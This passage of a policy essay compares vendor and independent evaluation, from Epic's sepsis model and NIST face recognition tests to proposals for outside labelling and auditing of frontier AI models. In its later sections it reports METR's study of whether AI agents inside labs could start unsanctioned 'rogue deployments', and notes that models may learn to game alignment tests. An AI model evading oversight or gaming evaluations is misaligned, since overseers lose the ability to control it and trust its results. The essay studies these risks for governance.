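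Other results support Singh's explanation. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite a 2023 hospital study by Cull and colleagues that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and got 0.83, the top of Epic's range. The patients also differed, so the definition may not fully explain the result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies and got 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

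Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply. The company said that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, which would suit a team that wants to check many patients, and that each hospital needs to tune the threshold for its own staff. The researchers had used a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. At that setting, the model alerted staff to 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases. The threshold has no effect on the AUC, so the researchers' choice of threshold cannot explain the drop to 0.63.

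Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The researchers had put such patients at only 7% of those with sepsis. Roughly 2,700 of the 38,455 stays involved sepsis, and 7% of that is about 190, so the two figures probably describe the same patients.

### A warning that comes after the doctor

In a later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the timing matters. They scored the first version on 77,582 hospital stays, keeping the definition of sepsis the same and changing only which predictions counted.

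| Predictions counted | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Those that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than chance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids or a relevant blood test before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor had already spotted the problem. Some of the drop comes instead from having less information about a patient early in a stay. A simple model that ignored clinicians' orders also got worse, falling from 0.60 to 0.51.

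The 0.87 in the top row is higher than any figure Epic had claimed. If the Michigan researchers had counted every prediction, their independent test would have made the product look better than Epic's own test did.

### When the vendor adopts a public definition

Epic released a second version in November 2022, trained on Sepsis-3, a published medical definition based on suspected infection and organ failure. Each hospital retrains the model on its own records. Epic told outside researchers in a video meeting that its own tests gave an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86.

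Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) then tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at four health systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 patient visits, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. Epic's new figures therefore held up when tested by a team that included Wong and Singh, whose 2021 study had contradicted the company.

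Epic and the outside evaluators reported similar AUCs once they used the same definition. But Epic had also changed the type of model, and Dutta and colleagues suggest that retraining at each hospital may explain why the second version performs as well elsewhere as it did in Epic's tests. Even with this agreement on the AUC, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis when the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

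Epic still had some influence over which cases counted. It advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count is not yet available, because those scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues followed this advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count, which removed 10% of sepsis cases at one health system and 30% at Michigan. If the excluded patients count as missed, Michigan's recall falls from 60% to 42%. Excluding them is a fair way to judge the scores the model produces, but a hospital deciding how much to rely on the alarm needs the 42% figure.

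Outside definitions also leave many choices open. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently at a group of Massachusetts hospitals, so its scores could not affect treatment. They compared the scores from 198,494 visits with three established definitions, none written by Epic.

| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUC | Precision at a balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 | 7% |
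| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health tracking | 3,881 | 0.85 | 6% |

This comparison is the clearest evidence that the definition alone can change measured performance, because the patients and the scores were identical. A vendor would pick SEP-1 to report a high AUC or Sepsis-3 to report high precision. Using an outsider's definition restrains the vendor only if someone chooses it before seeing the results.

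The definitions often select different patients. *Comparison of sepsis definitions as automated criteria* applied several of them to 286,759 hospital visits. Sepsis-3 identified 21,550 cases and the Adult Sepsis Event definition identified 12,494, but only 7,763 cases met both, less than a third of those that met at least one of the two.

The second version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions, although the evidence is mixed. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians had shown any sign of recognising sepsis, the AUC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. Dutta and colleagues also conclude that there was no significant loss, but in their results the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test, a blood test doctors order when they suspect sepsis. Precision rose in the same comparison, so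 the mix of patients may have changed as well.

Hospital staff help create the label under all these arrangements. As Wong and colleagues applied it, Sepsis-3 counts only patients whose clinicians ordered both antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. A case that everyone overlooks is never counted. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order both, which helps the alert count as correct. Sepsis rates at the four health systems did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small.

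Researchers running these tests did not need Epic's permission to see the outcomes, because the hospitals held both the scores and the medical records. But they could not make anyone act on the results. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

### NIST's hidden photographs

Face recognition software either compares a face with one known face, as a phone does when it unlocks, or searches a database for a match. According to GCN (2018), NIST has accepted software for one-to-one comparison tests at any time since 2017, and it turned to testing database searches in early 2018.

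Vendors submit face recognition software that fits an interface NIST specifies, and NIST runs it without needing to know how it works. For its 2019 test of database searches, NIST mainly used 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people, along with smaller collections of webcam images, side views, and pictures by photojournalists and amateurs. NIST does not give developers the images, so they can't train on them or leave out the difficult ones. OpenAI, by contrast, had access to most of the FrontierMath problems on which it reported its score.

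NIST also defines the errors. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* explains that the main measure for database searches is the share of people in the database whom the software fails to find, at a threshold that limits false matches. A vendor therefore can't lower its miss rate by returning many wrong names. Holding every product to the same limit on false matches also leaves less room for the kind of argument that Epic and the Michigan researchers had about thresholds.

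In 2018, NIST reported that the best face recognition software missed fewer than 0.2% of people in a database of 12 million when given good photographs. NEC's software had a miss rate of 0.15% in the results released in July 2024, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). An older NIST report found that the worst products made roughly ten times as many errors as the best, which a buyer could not have learned from one vendor's brochure. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* also describes a 2019 study of how error rates differed between demographic groups for nearly 200 algorithms, a comparison few vendors would have had a reason to publish themselves.

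These tests show that an outsider can hold the data, define the errors and run the software for a whole industry. They are weaker evidence that doing so changes the results. NIST tests products rather than vendors' claims about them, so there is no vendor figure like Epic's 0.76 to 0.83 to compare with its results. NIST also controls every stage, so it is impossible to tell how much of the benefit comes from hiding the photographs.

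### Why identity is easier to label than harm

Whether two photographs show the same person is settled before anyone runs face recognition software, and it doesn't take a panel of experts to decide, so NIST can take millions of labels from the records that came with the pictures. Sepsis is harder to label because it has several respectable definitions that identify different patients. Whether a chatbot's reply harmed someone depends on who read it and what they did next. A dangerous capability is harder still to label, because it concerns what a model could do to a real target that nobody will let it attack.

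Identity records contain mistakes, and these matter more as software improves. Suppose a product misses 1,500 people in a million searches, or 0.15%. If one photograph in 2,000 is filed under the wrong name, as many as 500 of those misses could be errors in the records rather than the software. A clerk can correct a wrong name by checking the original record, but when two doctors disagree about whether a patient had sepsis, there may be no record that settles it.

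Large collections also reduce the effect of luck on scores. A vendor gains little by submitting many versions and advertising the best one when each score comes from a million searches. With a true miss rate of 0.2%, chance would typically move the result by less than 0.01 percentage points. Tests of harm need labels based on expert judgment, which cost far more, so these tests tend to be small enough for luck to matter.

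### What a laboratory test of faces leaves out

NIST acknowledges in its older report that it used archived pictures and did not observe people in front of cameras, so it did not measure how long a traveller spends at an electronic passport gate or whether the gate opens. In 2018, NIST also found that at least 10% of images were so aged or of such poor quality that true matches looked no more convincing than false ones, and a person had to decide. In those cases, the accuracy of a police search depends partly on the officer who reviews the candidates, which a test of the software alone does not measure.

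Precision also depends on how many wanted people walk past the camera. Suppose a shop compares 10,000 customers a day with a list of banned shoplifters, and one customer is on the list. If the software wrongly matches 0.3% of the others, staff will get about 30 false alarms and one correct one. Precision is then about 3%, and the shop could quote an excellent miss rate from NIST while still stopping 30 innocent people a day.

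To measure that, someone would have to record what happened after each alert wherever the system is used. The shop or police force that bought the software would usually keep those records, and it would decide what counted as a correct match.

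## What independent label definition would require for frontier models

Most of a frontier model's answers are harder to check than a face match, so an outside grader first has to define what counts as correct.

Suppose a developer announces that fewer than one in a thousand of its chatbot's replies to users in crisis are inappropriate. The claim is invented, but it resembles the figures OpenAI published in October 2025. A reader would want these safeguards before relying on it.

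| Requirement | What it prevents | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A definition fixed before anyone sees results | Choosing whichever meaning of "inappropriate" the model passes | None, only a dated public copy |
| Authors whom the developer neither picks nor pays directly | A lenient definition written to keep a client | Enough knowledge of the product to know how it fails |
| Random samples of real use, including replies the developer counted as fine | An error rate that covers only complaints or known problems | Users' private conversations |
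| Test material the developer has not seen | Training to the test, or releasing whichever version scores best on it | A way to run the model without showing the developer the questions |
| Published disagreement among labellers | A single figure that conceals the doubtful cases | Each labeller's separate verdicts |
| A route for settling disputes | The developer having the last word on its own errors | The evidence behind each disputed label |
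| A record of every change to the definition | Progress that exists only because the definition changed | Old versions, and old cases to score again |
| A say over the pass mark | A pass mark set at whatever level the model reached | Estimates of how many people each error affects |

### Who writes the definitions now

Several laws, codes and proposals give outsiders a part in testing frontier models, but fewer let them define what the tests measure. The table includes a proposal from AVERI and a plan for legislation from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. AVERI is a non-profit that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded to promote outside audits of AI companies.

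| Arrangement | Who writes the definition | Who runs the test or checks the claim |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | The developer, within areas of risk that the Code lists | The developer, normally with outside evaluators |
| California's SB 53 | Lawmakers define a catastrophe; the developer defines the abilities that could cause one | The developer, with government bodies checking its claims |
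| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| UK and US government institutes | The institute, for its own tests | The institute |
| METR's four-company study | METR | METR |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic | METR |
| AVERI's proposed audits | The developer, plus any outside standard that exists | An independent auditor |
| Amodei's November 2026 plan | Open, though the government would decide which risks are unacceptable | Government agencies or organisations they license |

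Independent experts drafted the EU Code, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Every signatory must assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. Bad replies to people in crisis are not among them. Each signatory decides for itself how to divide a danger into levels and which levels are acceptable, then justifies its choices to the EU's AI Office. It can also do without outside evaluators if it searches for qualified ones and finds none.

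California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. No developer can test for that directly, so each sets thresholds for the abilities that might lead to it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a system in which government bodies trust companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, but verify their claims. California will need more evaluation capacity to do this. The law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

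The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, can choose their own tasks and decide what counts as success. AISI did so with its Zero Energy network. But no rule requires a developer to adopt an institute's result when rating a model under its own safety framework, so OpenAI could have kept a lower rating for GPT-6 Astra whatever AISI found.

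METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came closer to defining a label for the industry. METR asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but lacked the means to make them highly robust. Because METR chose the definition, its conclusion means the same thing at all four companies, which it would not if each company had applied its own threshold.

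METR uses Anthropic's definitions when it reviews the company's risk reports, but it can still reach a different label. In 2025, METR saw the internal evidence Anthropic had used to rule that Claude Opus 4 was below one of its autonomy thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

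AVERI's auditors would verify a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with outside standards. Deeper access would give them more confidence in their conclusions. Such an audit could confirm the one-in-a-thousand claim, but the developer would still decide what counts as "inappropriate" unless someone had written a standard for crisis replies.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a stronger law than Anthropic (2026) proposed in June. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), government agencies or organisations they license would test every frontier model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The government could block a model's release, or even its training, if it judged the risk unacceptable. The June proposal would only require developers to engage external evaluators, and would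 probably let developers choose them. Under either plan, someone would still have to write the rubrics, and if licensed testers borrowed the developers' own, they would be in much the same position as the auditors who checked ShotSpotter's 97% accuracy figure.

### Fixing the words before the results

A "user in crisis" could be anyone who mentions suicide, or only someone who describes a plan. An "inappropriate" reply could be only one that gives dangerous information, or also one that changes the subject. The claim also counts replies instead of conversations, which gives a lower failure rate. If one reply in 1,000 is bad and each conversation contains 40 replies, about 4% of conversations will include a bad one. A developer that sees the results first can choose the definitions and the unit of counting that make the claim true.

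Publishing a dated definition before anyone draws the sample prevents this and takes almost no effort. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers already do something similar when they set thresholds for dangerous abilities in advance. But developers can amend those thresholds later, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their frameworks close to a release.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to settle standards for loss of control. In Cotra's view, nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies' claims about it are too imprecise to confirm or refute. Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence, testing a hypothesis in many ways and publishing as much as they can.

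One argument against a regulator fixing a permanent definition of loss of control now is that companies could spend years satisfying a poor one while the real danger grew. An investigator still has to decide what would count as a rogue deployment before deciding whether one is plausible, but can choose a better definition for the next study. The argument is much weaker for crisis replies, because clinicians have long experience of judging what to say to a suicidal patient.

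### Authors the developer does not choose

In Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more honestly after researchers stopped factories from choosing and paying them. For frontier models, a regulator could collect a levy from developers and use it to commission label definitions. Clinicians, suicide researchers and people who have been through a crisis might write the definitions for crisis replies. The developer could comment on a draft, since it knows where its model tends to fail, but the definition should not need its approval.

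METR satisfies part of this requirement. According to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies have given it access to models and free use of them. But it still depends on companies' permission for access. In the four-company study, any participant could have left silently before approving the release of its non-public information. METR acknowledges that the need to stay on good terms influenced the study's design and some smaller decisions. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

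Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own equity in the developer they assess or depend on it financially. But Anthropic chose its own evaluators: METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. It acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it would be an awkward choice to define when AI does harm.

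Outside authors may know too little about frontier models, a problem that access can reduce. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviews Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In October, six METR evaluators began work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

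Defining a label may not require much knowledge of AI. A psychiatrist can recognise a dangerous reply without knowing how the model produced it. Independent definition is harder for loss of control, because few people outside the companies have the relevant experience. METR works with AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office, so a regulator seeking a second opinion on METR's definitions might end up asking some of the same people.

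A definition written by officials could also become partisan. The Trump administration has already barred federal agencies from buying models that it considers ideological. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the federal government twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models within five weeks last summer. An official definition of political bias, or of a good reply to a distressed teenager asking about abortion, could change after every election.

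Amodei wants any decision to block a model to follow "a well-defined administrative process", to avoid arbitrary or secret judgements. That would restrain officials who apply a definition, but officials could still follow the proper procedure and write a partisan definition. On contested subjects, it would be safer for the state to pay for the definition and require its use, but leave the wording to a professional body.

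### How many replies someone would have to read

Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Using a random sample to decide what to report would take that choice away from Anthropic.

If a fraction p of all replies is bad, the chance of finding no bad ones in a random sample of n is:

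(1 − p)ⁿ

When p is one in 1,000 and n is about 3,000, this comes to 5%. A sample of 3,000 with no bad replies would support the developer's claim at the usual 95% confidence level. But such a small sample is unfair to the developer. If the true rate were one in 2,000, the claim would be correct, yet the sample would contain at least one bad reply 78% of the time. A sample of 19,500 allows up to 12 bad replies at the same confidence level, and gives a developer with that true rate a good chance of passing.

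| True rate of bad replies | Chance of none in 3,000 | Chance of 12 or fewer in 19,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 81% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 500 | 0.2% | almost 0% |

The sample should include only one reply per user, because several bad replies in one conversation probably share a cause. If three clinicians each spend five minutes on every reply, labelling 19,500 replies takes about 4,900 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. A large AI company could easily afford that.

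Finding the replies is harder. Suppose a chatbot sends 100 million replies, of which 50,000 go to users in crisis. The developer's software flags 200,000 replies as possibly relevant, including 45,000 of the 50,000. Clinicians who reviewed only the flagged replies might find that 20 of those 45,000 were bad, a rate well within the claim.

The other 5,000 replies went to people whose distress the software did not recognise, and the chatbot may well have missed it too. If 2% of those replies were bad, they would add 100 bad replies and bring the overall rate to 120 in 50,000, or 2.4 per thousand. The claim would then be false, even though the flagged sample supported it.

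A labeller looking for the missing replies by random sampling would have to read about 20,000 ordinary replies for each reply to a user in crisis. Outsiders could search more efficiently by building their own detection software, or by checking the earlier replies in conversations where a user eventually revealed a crisis. If they could do neither, the developer should narrow its claim to the conversations its software detects.

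None of the arrangements in the table guarantees an outsider a random sample of users' conversations. People have good reason to object to strangers reading what they wrote about suicide, even with the names removed. Clinicians could work in a secure room and take out only their labels. Someone independent would also have to draw the sample and inspect the sampling code, or the developer could leave out awkward conversations without anyone noticing. METR's employee-like access might allow this inspection if Anthropic extended it to user data.

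### When the labellers disagree

At a rate of one in 1,000, labelling mistakes can matter more than chance. If a clinician wrongly rejects just 1% of good replies, a sample of 19,500 will produce about 195 false errors, enough to hide a true count of 12. Using several clinicians helps, but someone has to decide how many of them must object before a reply counts as inappropriate. A hypothetical set of results shows how much that choice can matter.

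| Rule for "inappropriate" | Replies out of 19,500 | Rate per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three clinicians objects | 390 | 20 |
| At least two object | 60 | 3.1 |
| All three object | 9 | 0.5 |

The developer's claim holds only under the last rule. But that rule misses many bad replies, because if each clinician independently recognises 85% of them, all three will recognise only 61%. Publishing the three rates would show readers that the claim depends on the rule. The official result should still use one rule chosen in advance.

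The developer should be able to challenge a label, but it will challenge only the labels that count against it. If it disputes all nine and wins four, the official count falls to five, while any labeling mistakes among the other 19,491 replies remain. A panel that hears disputes should therefore also recheck a random sample of undisputed replies, without being told which replies were disputed.

METR and Anthropic have an informal version of such a process. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February risk report, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed, and expected Anthropic to revise the report. But when METR and Anthropic still disagree, as they do over the early-warning threshold, no third party can decide between them. Social media users in the EU can appeal to outside bodies, though platforms often ignore their decisions.

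Readers need to see the evidence to judge a dispute for themselves. Under its earlier terms with METR, Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted a review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but it redacted nothing. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could freely publish its main conclusions. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

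METR adds that much of the missing evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation. Greater access made the verdict better informed but harder for outsiders to check. A second evaluator with the same access could reduce this problem by interpreting the evidence separately and publishing its own conclusion.

### Questions the developer has not seen

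A sample of real conversations will include few examples of rare but serious situations, such as a parent describing a plan to harm a child. Testers need prepared questions for those situations, and the developer should not see the questions beforehand. NIST can hide its photographs because it runs the vendors' software itself, but frontier developers usually run their models on their own servers, where they could record every question a tester sends. Testers would need either a copy of the model or a developer's binding promise to keep no record. Writing new questions for each round is safest.

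New questions stop a model from memorising answers, but it can still learn what an official definition rewards. If the rubric gives credit for mentioning a crisis line, developers will train their models to mention one, perhaps to users who have just explained that they called it and got no answer. Companies' own alignment tests already have this problem. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game them. Checking official scores against a sample of real conversations would help, if the labellers used their full judgement rather than just the same checklist.

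Secrecy is more important for biological and cyber tests, because the questions could help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. Researchers then measure how much the model raises their success rate. Only people with clearance should see those steps. But an outside body could publish the threshold for counting a model as dangerous, say an increase of ten percentage points in the success rate, without helping an attacker.

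The hazard is therefore a good reason to restrict who sees the material, but not to let the developer write the definition. Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find, as it did with FrontierMath, so a second cleared team should check any secret answer key.

### Changing the definition and setting the pass mark

Of the requirements on the list, current rules come closest to meeting the one for recording changes. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Signatories of the EU Code must log what they changed and why.

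A log of changes to the definition does not show how much each change affected the results, so labellers have to score old cases again under the new definition. Suppose a developer reports 2.0 bad replies per thousand in one year and 0.8 the next, after narrowing the definition. If the first year's rate is 0.9 under the new definition, nearly all of the apparent progress came from changing the definition.

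OpenAI estimates that 150,000 of every 100 million users show signs of suicidal intent in a given week. If a chatbot sends each of them 20 replies, a standard that allows one bad reply in a thousand would permit up to 3,000 bad replies a week for every 100 million users. Clinicians can advise on how dangerous those replies would be, but they have no special authority to decide that 3,000 is acceptable. Former patients and bereaved families should have a say as well. A very strict standard could also push the chatbot to send everyone who sounds sad to a crisis line, so the definition of a bad reply should include unnecessary referrals.

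Developers are now proposing limits on the pace of AI development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies each adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text before the later training that teaches it to write code, solve science problems and act as an assistant. A company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

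Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but warns that a limit based on loss has drawbacks. Loss does not depend on the later training, so a company could presumably make its model much more capable while staying under the limit. The monitoring milestone could be even easier to get around because it is harder to measure.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three measures: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Outside evaluators would monitor these measures, but Anthropic wrote them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A leading company could benefit from a limit that holds back its rivals. Amodei himself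 writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### Several definitions instead of one

Outsiders can also choose a bad label. New York's police, who had no stake in ShotSpotter's profits, agreed to a formula under which false alarms raised the company's score. American officials measure reoffending by arrests. An outsider who defines the label has less reason to favour the developer, but may still misunderstand the problem or have a cause to promote.

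A regulator could guard against this by commissioning several definitions and applying them all to the same cases. One group of clinicians might define an inappropriate reply by the risk of physical harm. People who have been suicidal might also include replies that made them feel dismissed, and the developer could submit its own definition. The replies would already be in the secure room, so this would mainly require more of the labellers' time. If the rates came out at 0.5, 4 and 0.4 per thousand, readers would learn that the model rarely gives dangerous advice but more often seems cold, which a single rate would not show.

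The developer would advertise the 0.4. The regulator would have to choose the definitions before testing and require any company that quotes one result to publish the others beside it. It would also have to limit the number of definitions, since a company with 20 to choose from would nearly always find one that gives a favorable result.

Using several definitions works less well when a government must decide whether to block a release. If a model has to pass under every definition, whoever writes the strictest one can block the release, and if passing under one is enough, whoever writes the most lenient one can clear it. A regulator would probably need to name one definition for the legal decision and treat the rest as grounds for further investigation.

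Some competing definitions already exist. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American states and other countries disagree on key definitions in their rules for frontier AI. A single national standard would be simpler for developers, but in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei says he wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed. He also argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued. A jury would then decide whether the company had taken reasonable care, a standard that neither the developer nor an AI regulator wrote, but only after someone had been hurt.
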